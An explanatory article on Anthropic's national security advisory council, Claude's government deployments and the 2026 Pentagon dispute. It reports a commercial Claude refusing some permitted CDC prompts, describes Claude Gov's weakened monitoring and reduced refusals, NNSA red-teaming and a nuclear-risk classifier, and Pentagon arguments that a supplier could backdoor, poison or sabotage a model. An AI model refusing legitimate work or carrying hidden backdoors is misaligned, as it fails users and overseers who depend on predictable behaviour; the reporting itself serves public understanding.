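# Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council

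## What the council is and who sits on it

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, founded it with five colleagues in 2021, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share offering, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

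Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council is a group of eleven former senators and officials chosen to advise the company on work for the United States and allied governments. Anthropic named them on 27 August 2025, a month after it signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the military's use of Claude.

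Anthropic (2025) described the council's task in *Introducing the Anthropic National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council*. The council was meant to help the United States and "closely allied democracies" build and keep a technological advantage. Its members would help Anthropic find and develop high-impact uses of AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, and deepen the company's partnerships with public institutions. They would also support industry standards that promote a "race to the top", Anthropic's phrase for the hope that one company's good practice will push competitors to match it.

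Most of the council's mandate is about finding uses for Claude. Akash Sriram wrote for Reuters that the council would help shape standards for "security, ethics and compliance", which sounds more like oversight than anything in Anthropic's wording. Anthropic mentioned "responsible" applications, but did not say the council would draft or review the usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of Claude.

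Luke James took the commercial reading further in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. He thought Anthropic was securing its place in a lucrative market, and that insiders from the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would help it get computing hardware and more freedom on policy. The claim about the market fits the council's mandate well enough. The claim about hardware is James's inference from the council's membership, since Anthropic did not mention chips or computing power among the council's tasks.

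### The eleven members

Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* carried the full list, with the outside posts that members held at the launch.

| Member | Main government posts | Outside posts at the launch | Served mainly with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri; member of the Select Committee on Intelligence | Boards of Nightwing and Tenet Healthcare; HB Strategies | Republicans |
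| David S. Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence | Lecturer at Yale Law School | Democrats |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security; Trilateral Commission; trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Republicans |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel; general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence | None listed | Democrats |
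| Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty | Administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Chief executive, Wolverine Global | Republicans |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson; senior director at the National Security Council | VEON; US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Republicans |
| Jill M. Hruby | Administrator of the NNSA; earlier director of Sandia National Laboratories | None listed | Democrats |
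| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer | Hoover Institution; Special Competitive Studies Project; US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Democrats |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency; executive director of US Cyber Command | None listed | Career civil servant |
| Patrick M. Shanahan | Acting Secretary of Defense | Chief executive, Spirit AeroSystems; boards of Leidos and CAE | Republicans |
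| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chairman of the Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense | University of Chicago Institute of Politics; MSNBC | Democrats |

Anthropic called the group bipartisan, and its eleven members are five Republicans, five Democrats and Luber, who spent 38 years in the civil service. Fontaine's classification is the least certain. He counts as a Republican here because he worked for McCain, but he now runs a think tank whose two founders both served Democratic presidents. If he were grouped with Luber instead, the council would still be bipartisan, with four Republicans, five Democrats and two others.

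A council can be balanced between the parties without having access to the people in office. Gordon-Hagerty, Hodges and Shanahan had all worked in Donald Trump's first administration, but nobody on the list had worked in the second, which was seven months old at the launch. Hodges probably had the most current Republican connection, since his former boss Mike Johnson was still Speaker of the House.

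After intelligence, the most common expertise on the council is nuclear weapons. Gordon-Hagerty ran the NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, under Trump, and Hruby ran it under Joe Biden. Two of eleven seats is a lot for former heads of one mid-sized agency, and Anthropic was already working with that agency when it chose them.

Four members worked in intelligence or its oversight. Cohen helped run the CIA, Luber defended government networks at the National Security Agency, Blunt sat on the Senate committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, and Fonzone was the intelligence director's lawyer. Tester and Shanahan know how the Pentagon gets and spends its money. Tester chaired the subcommittee that oversaw some $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending, and Shanahan spent more than three decades at Boeing before going to the Pentagon. Hodges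 and Kuiken were the senior national security staffers to the leaders of the two chambers of Congress, and both work on China. Fontaine specializes in foreign policy.

The list includes no AI researchers and nobody from a civil liberties organisation. Fonzone is the closest to a specialist in the limits of government power, because he worked at the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows it to do.

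### What the council can do, and where the power lies

A corporate advisory council gives advice that management is free to ignore. Its members can tell the company what an agency needs, whom to call, how a budget line is created and which proposals Congress will dislike. Their names also give the company some credibility with officials who used to work for them. They cannot sign or refuse a contract. Anthropic describes the council's work mainly with the verb "help" and gives the council no vote or veto.

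The Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, has legal power over the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced it, described five financially disinterested trustees who could select and remove a share of the board of directors that would grow over time to a majority. According to the prospectus, the Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, with no right to profits and almost no voting rights beyond electing and removing the Class T directors. Those directors make up a majority of the authorised board. Sitting trustees choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic credited the Trust with appointing Jay Kreps, a technology executive, to the board.

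The Trust's power is also limited. The seven founders together hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who follows the AI industry, concluded that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. The trustees still have far more power than the council. The cover of the prospectus describes what the trustees, founders, employees and ordinary stockholders may each vote on, but does not mention the council.

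Fontaine sits on both the council and the Trust. He was already a trustee when the council began. When Anthropic announced his appointment to the Trust, it cited his time at the National Security Council, at the State Department, in Congress and on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. He helps decide who sits on Anthropic's board, and he also advises the managers whom the board supervises, on business that the board may later have to judge. Anthropic expects its trustees to advise the leadership as well as pick directors, which makes the overlap less unusual. But it still gives one of the few people with formal power over the company a part in developing its government work.

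In Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), Jacob Davis objected to Fontaine's seat on the Trust, arguing that it reflects a merging of Anthropic with the national security establishment and that the choice of trustees shows what the company takes humanity's interests to be. But Fontaine was one of four trustees when Davis wrote, with a fifth seat vacant, and another trustee, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, is not a defense figure. Davis is more convincing in treating the appointment as deliberate, since Anthropic lists national security among the kinds of expertise it wants on the Trust.

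The double role could matter most when it comes to money. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic stated that trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service. It has not announced whether council members receive a fee or whether any of them hold shares. This information became more important in November 2026, when the shares acquired a market price.

### Outside posts and conflicts of interest

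Several members joined the council while holding posts at organizations whose interests could conflict with Anthropic's or overlap too closely with them. Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a large contractor to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Such a company might buy Claude, resell it inside its own systems, or compete with Anthropic for contracts, and its directors owe it a legal duty. Blunt sat on the board of Nightwing, a cyber company, and cybersecurity is the first field Anthropic named in the council's mandate. He also held a senior position at HB Strategies, a government affairs firm.

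Such overlaps are common among retired officials in Washington, and boards usually manage them by having the person leave the room. It is unknown whether council members do this. Anthropic disclosed the outside posts in its own announcement, but no recusal rule for the council appears to be public, nor does any reply from the company or the members about the overlaps.

Hodges and Kuiken raise a harder problem because they also hold public posts, as commissioners on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in 2000 to investigate the security implications of trade with China and to recommend legislation. Its subjects include technology and supply chains, in which an AI company has a direct stake. Kuiken has made public appearances as a commissioner to discuss Nvidia, whose chips much of the AI industry depends on. Both men were commissioners before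 they became Anthropic's advisers. According to the commission's *Josh Hodges, Chris Slevin Appointed to U.S.-China Commission* (2025), Speaker Johnson appointed Hodges in May 2025, three months before the council existed.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission discloses both men's council seats in its online biographies, *Michael Kuiken* and *Joshua Hodges*. Kuiken is now the Commission's vice chair and also runs Silver Valley Strategies, which advises chief executives and investors on government strategy. Schumer has reappointed him for a term that lasts to the end of 2027. Commissioners serve two-year terms, so Schumer probably reappointed Kuiken after he had joined the council, and if so did not see the seat as a bar. Neither biography includes a rule on when a commissioner should step aside.

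The two roles came close together on 17 February 2026, when Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, testified at the Commission's hearing *India, China, and the Balance of Power in the Indo-Pacific* (2026). The agenda listed Chhabra only as a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University where Kuiken and Hodges are also fellows. *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra* (2026) gives the same affiliation and opens by thanking the Commission's chair and "Vice Chair Kuiken". The witness biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra* (2026), does include the Anthropic job.

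The significance of this overlap is easy to overstate. Two other commissioners, Hal Brands and Jonathan Stivers, chaired the hearing, which was about relations between India and China. Another witness came from Fontaine's think tank, and a third advised the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Kuiken also advises, so these connections partly reflect how few people do this work in Washington. Still, the agenda alone did not show that a witness worked for a company that two of the commissioners advise.

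An earlier case at Anthropic was handled more strictly. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, left the Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to the LessWrong forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Fontaine also runs an organisation that does policy work, including on the government's access to computing power, but he has kept both his seats. The difference may be that RAND does far more business with the government, but Anthropic has not given a reason.

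### After the launch

In August 2025 Anthropic promised to name more members "in the coming months". More than fifteen months later, it does not appear to have named any, and there is no public sign that anyone has left. Anthropic did recruit another veteran of the first Trump White House, former deputy chief of staff Chris Liddell, but he joined its board of directors, where he has a vote.

The best evidence that the council still exists is its members' biographies. The Commission's entry for Kuiken, from its 2026 reporting cycle, lists him as a current member. Hodges's entry does the same and gives his new main job as partner at Ridgeline Advocacy Group, where he advises businesses on government strategy and crisis communications. Anthropic has not announced a chair, terms of office or a meeting schedule for the council, and no advice from it seems to have been made public.

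## The government work the council was formed to advise on

When Anthropic named the council, most of its government business was already in place. Claude was running on classified networks, the Pentagon had signed a two-year agreement, and federal agencies could get Claude for a dollar. The council's job was to help Anthropic build on those deals.

### How Claude entered the government

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, dates the company's preparations for federal work to 2023. Anthropic's usage policy did not let ordinary customers analyse foreign intelligence, even if it was lawfully collected, so the company wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies. These let an agency use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis within its legal powers, such as combating human trafficking or identifying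 covert influence and sabotage campaigns.

In November 2024, Anthropic got its models onto classified networks through two larger contractors. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to defense and intelligence agencies, put the Claude 3 and 3.5 models into its AI Platform, and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud computing. The system ran at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security standard for cloud systems that hold information up to the "secret" level, one step below top secret. Anthropic and Palantir said agencies could use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials decide quickly "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Agencies reached Claude through Palantir's product, so Anthropic did not serve them directly.

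Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, came next. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025, again through partners' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit. Anthropic announced the models in June 2025. Only customers who work in classified environments can use them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product as saying the models could run in top secret environments.

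Anthropic built Claude Gov using feedback from agencies. Anthropic said Claude Gov refuses less often than its other models when handling classified material, and is better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, at languages that matter to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. The intended uses included strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis, and threat assessment. Anthropic published no test results with the announcement, so the size of these improvements is unknown.

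Anthropic also needed official permission for both itself and Claude. After 18 months of checks, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets Pentagon contractors, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, allowing it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude at the "High" level of FedRAMP, its security programme for cloud products, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the top levels for sensitive but unclassified information. The authorisations opened up a great deal of civilian and military work, but did not cover classified information.

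### The Pentagon agreement

Anthropic made its first direct agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon, awarded the company a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many of the usual federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under the agreement.

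Under the agreement, Anthropic expected to identify where advanced AI could help most and build prototypes for those uses, fine-tuned on Pentagon data. It also expected to work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and to exchange performance data and operational feedback with the Pentagon. The CDAO, which gave three rival companies awards with the same ceiling, wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of tasks instead of answering one question at a time (CDAO, 2025).

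The work seems to have been at an early stage when Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down in 2026, so the Pentagon had probably spent much less than $200 million. In its complaint, Anthropic describes scoping out possible uses, with a prototype to come "eventually", though it adds that the Pentagon had judged Claude the best solution for some of the proposals.

The Pentagon's heaviest use of Claude appears to have been through contractors rather than the publicized agreement. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described Claude as "extensively deployed" for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, and other tasks. Citing press reports, Anthropic said in its complaint that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. The council's potential subject matter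 was therefore much broader than the publicized agreement.

### The one-dollar deal and its successor

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced the last of the 2025 deals on 12 August. The deal was open to all three branches of the federal government at $1 per agency for up to a year (GSA, 2025). It covered Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, and agencies could use the latter for sensitive unclassified work. Anthropic would also provide technical help.

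According to GSA's announcement, this deal covered Claude for Government. The court called the product Claude Gov, but GSA is the better source here. The deal gave civil servants and congressional staff a secure version of an office product, while the Claude Gov models for national security work stayed on classified systems.

Sources also disagree about the price. GSA announced $1 per agency, but Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, put it at $1 per user. Either way, Anthropic was charging almost nothing for Claude, presumably in the hope that agencies would come to rely on it and pay more later. GSA ended the deal during the 2026 dispute, but it was in force again by September, when Anthropic extended it to 31 October.

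On 27 October 2026, a discount replaced the earlier arrangement. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 40% discount for governments, with no minimum spend, that includes state, local, tribal and territorial governments for the first time. GSA's price list, *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence"), shows the discount on Claude Enterprise lasting until January 2029. Agencies now pay for the amount of text the model processes, which makes bills hard to predict, as analysts at the research firm Gartner warned in a forecast cited in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

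Anthropic estimates that the new agreement will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, governments would pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion for Claude services with a list price of $2.5 billion. That payment would be several times the ceiling on the Pentagon agreement and would come mostly from civilian and local government. About 500 federal, state and local organisations now use Claude, and use by federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

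Some of this work closely matches the council's mandate. In one of Anthropic's examples, a federal security team used the company's Claude Mythos model to find and patch a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical system. Human testers had missed the flaw a month earlier. Anthropic does not name the agency, so outsiders cannot check the account.

### How Claude Gov differs from the commercial model

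The court's order gives the most detailed public description of the controls on Claude Gov. Most of its facts come from declarations by Anthropic staff, but the government did not dispute them. The declarations describe three layers of protection on the commercial model, some of which also exist on Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic tailors the model so that it refuses fewer national security requests |
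| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene | A monitor records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Customers accept the general policy | Pentagon users work under a policy with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |

The biggest practical difference between Claude Gov and Anthropic's commercial service is monitoring. If a commercial customer asks for something dangerous, Anthropic's systems may detect it and intervene, but the same request to Claude Gov produces a score that Anthropic never sees. The company also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model.

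According to the court, once Anthropic supplies a Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access the model, change it or shut it down. The deployed model's behaviour stays the same unless Anthropic trains a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before they approve it. Therefore, only training can make Claude Gov refuse a request, and Anthropic has to finish that training before delivery.

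That leaves the usage policy, which for Pentagon work is only a contract term. If the Pentagon broke it, Anthropic would probably find out only from an official, a contractor or a journalist, and could then complain, sue or decline to supply the next model. Such a limit depends heavily on the customer's good faith. It can still influence a large bureaucracy whose lawyers read contracts, and the Pentagon cared enough about the wording to fight over it in 2026.

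The general policy is strict. Among other things, it prohibits customers from exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons and putting people under surveillance without their consent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also leaves room for contracts with different terms for government customers, and the company has used that room freely. By January 2026 the version for Pentagon work allowed:

- analysis of foreign intelligence
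- offensive cyber operations
- certain kinds of intelligence collection

Anthropic's first exceptions allowed intelligence analysis but not hacking. It later allowed most military work, but throughout it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In the complaint, Anthropic describes the second ban as applying to such warfare "without human oversight", and it lists support for military operations among Claude's proper uses.

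The choice of model matters. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, were using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of their prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but an agency that studies dangerous pathogens will naturally ask questions that resemble those of someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a commercial model's users might include such a person.

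Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission. In the later lawsuit, government lawyers cited the refusals as one reason the Pentagon had lost trust in the company. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The incident is weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave, since the CDC was not using it. It does support the narrower worry that a government user may discover a model's limits only when the model refuses to help.

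### The nuclear safeguards project

The government, through the NNSA, also helped Anthropic make Claude safer for everyone. The same physics explains both reactors and bombs, so a model that helps engineering students could also help a weapons programme. An AI company can hire experts to test its model on most dangerous subjects, but the most important facts about nuclear weapons are classified, so staff without access to them may be unable to tell whether an answer from Claude is dangerous or wrong.

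In April 2024 Anthropic and the NNSA began assessing whether Claude could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" the models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get dangerous information out of them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership's purpose a little differently, as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The agency may have been interested in Claude both as a risk and as a tool.

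The partners then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier, which works in real time.

The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 test prompts, a figure given in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

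In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were dangerous, so if the total was just over 300, only about 80 were harmless. That is a small sample to support Anthropic's conclusion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would still flag none of 80 harmless prompts about one time in five.

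The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic judged that it performed well in real use, but published no error rates for that stage.

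Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, six days before it named the council, and promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic later listed the joint development of the classifier among "past projects" in an account of its work with the Energy Department.

The 2026 dispute then disrupted the wider relationship. In early March the NNSA told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and it issued stop-work orders to the company. The court that suspended the government-wide ban on 26 March described those orders without mentioning the classifier. It is unclear whether the joint work has resumed or the classifier is still running. A stop-work order would not have forced Anthropic to switch off a classifier on its own service, but the company may have lost the expert help it needed to keep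 the classifier up to date.

The project is the most obvious link between the council and Anthropic's government work, because Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby hold seats on the council. But neither Anthropic's full account of the project nor its shorter announcement mentions them. The partnership began while Hruby was running the NNSA, so she may have known about it or approved it. The evidence connecting Gordon-Hagerty to it is even weaker, because she had left the agency years before.

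## The 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its contractual limits on the use of Claude. The dispute eventually narrowed to two of them, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

### The negotiation

The request came during talks on whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

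Amodei handled the talks himself, trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026. He presented the limits mostly as an engineering matter. In January he wrote that they came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

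On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the dispute, quotes the memorandum's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum helps the Pentagon's case because it suggests that at this stage Hegseth wanted the same terms from every AI company.

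The argument then became public. In a long essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. The press quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the "all lawful uses" term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies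 to supply what national defense needs.

The two threats are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon later justified the blacklisting by the risk that Anthropic would sabotage its own models, but a company forced to supply the military would have more reason to do that. The threats would be consistent if the Pentagon's only concern were that Claude was valuable without the limits and dangerous with them, since it would then have reason either to force Anthropic to drop the limits or to stop using Claude.

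Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The orders against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

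Taken literally, that last sentence would have stopped Amazon, a Pentagon contractor, from hosting Claude for anybody. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it. While it stood, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures lasted.

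The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. It was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic as a supplier or subcontractor on covered Pentagon systems, but did not bar contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. On the morning the notice arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had written the memorandum in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

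On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen at the beginning of September.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon objected partly on the principle that Congress, the courts and the president decide what the military may do, and that a supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes a share of that decision without having been elected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also denied wanting to use AI in the ways Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use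 of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

If the Pentagon had no plans to do either thing, the limits would have had little practical effect on it. It was worried about who would interpret them. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, and an officer planning an operation might not know whether Anthropic would consider a use of Claude a violation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He took this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy, but a military can reasonably reject having to call a vendor in the middle of a crisis.

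The other half of the case was about trust. In his four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael described Claude as a "black box" that could hold hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a war. He said the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, argued with the Pentagon in the press and questioned a use of Claude during an active operation.

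That last complaint concerned a remark an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor that supported the operation. The government's records do not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use.

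Government lawyers dropped part of their technical argument during the lawsuit. In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude in mid-operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the lawyers then argued that Anthropic could "poison" a future model before delivering it. This argument is more plausible, since Anthropic does train Claude's values and refusals into it, and nobody can yet understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. But it applies to every AI supplier, so the Pentagon still needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

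In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, gave the most moderate version of the Pentagon's argument. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected when a vendor the military already depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then cannot be certain what the product will do.

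### Anthropic's case

Anthropic set the limit on autonomous warfare because it considered Claude not reliable enough. The limit concerned uses in which Claude would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon without human involvement. Language models can misjudge situations in ways their developers did not intend, and a mistake in such an attack could kill the wrong people. The argument is about current models, so Anthropic could relax the limit later without contradicting it.

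Anthropic had a different reason for the surveillance limit, one that would still hold if models improved. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, in ways that existing law was not written to address. Much surveillance law dates from when even agencies that could lawfully collect records on millions of people lacked the staff to study them all. A model can do that work cheaply. A promise to obey the law therefore did little to reassure Anthropic, which objected that the law permits too much. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

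Anthropic answered the charge of potential sabotage by pointing out that it has no access to deployed models and that the Pentagon tests each new model. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and its audit of the Anthropic products it was using does not seem to have found any tampering.

Some commentators who disliked the blacklisting were also uneasy about the limits. The day after Anthropic sued, a columnist in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the government's action "a gross abuse" but advised the company that its red lines needed "some refinement". Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* described the limits as "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the terms for public bodies' use of a critical technology. It accepted that such restrictions are legal and common, but objected to companies using them to settle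 basic questions of privacy and national security.

That is a good argument for Congress to write rules on AI surveillance, but a weaker one for making Anthropic sell without limits in the meantime. A company that thinks the law has a gap can reasonably refuse to help the government use that gap. The Pentagon could likewise have stopped buying Claude, as Amodei had offered to help it do. By the time the case reached court, neither freedom was really in dispute, and the judges had to decide whether the Pentagon could go further and label Anthropic a security risk.

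### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes, according to a Lawfare report on one of the hearings. Congress assigned challenges under the newer statute directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the dispute, including Trump's order and Hegseth's post, went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

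| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defense legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
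| Court | Lin's district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the measures | 8 April: the court left the designation in force |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2-1 |

Lin first blocked the measures in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* and made her decision permanent in August. She held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts and hacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any.

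Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that five agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps, which she could not treat as final. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, leaned toward the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the supply chain risk designation but sped up the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* covered the hearing on 19 May, where Judge Neomi Rao called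 Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Republican presidents appointed all three judges on the panel.

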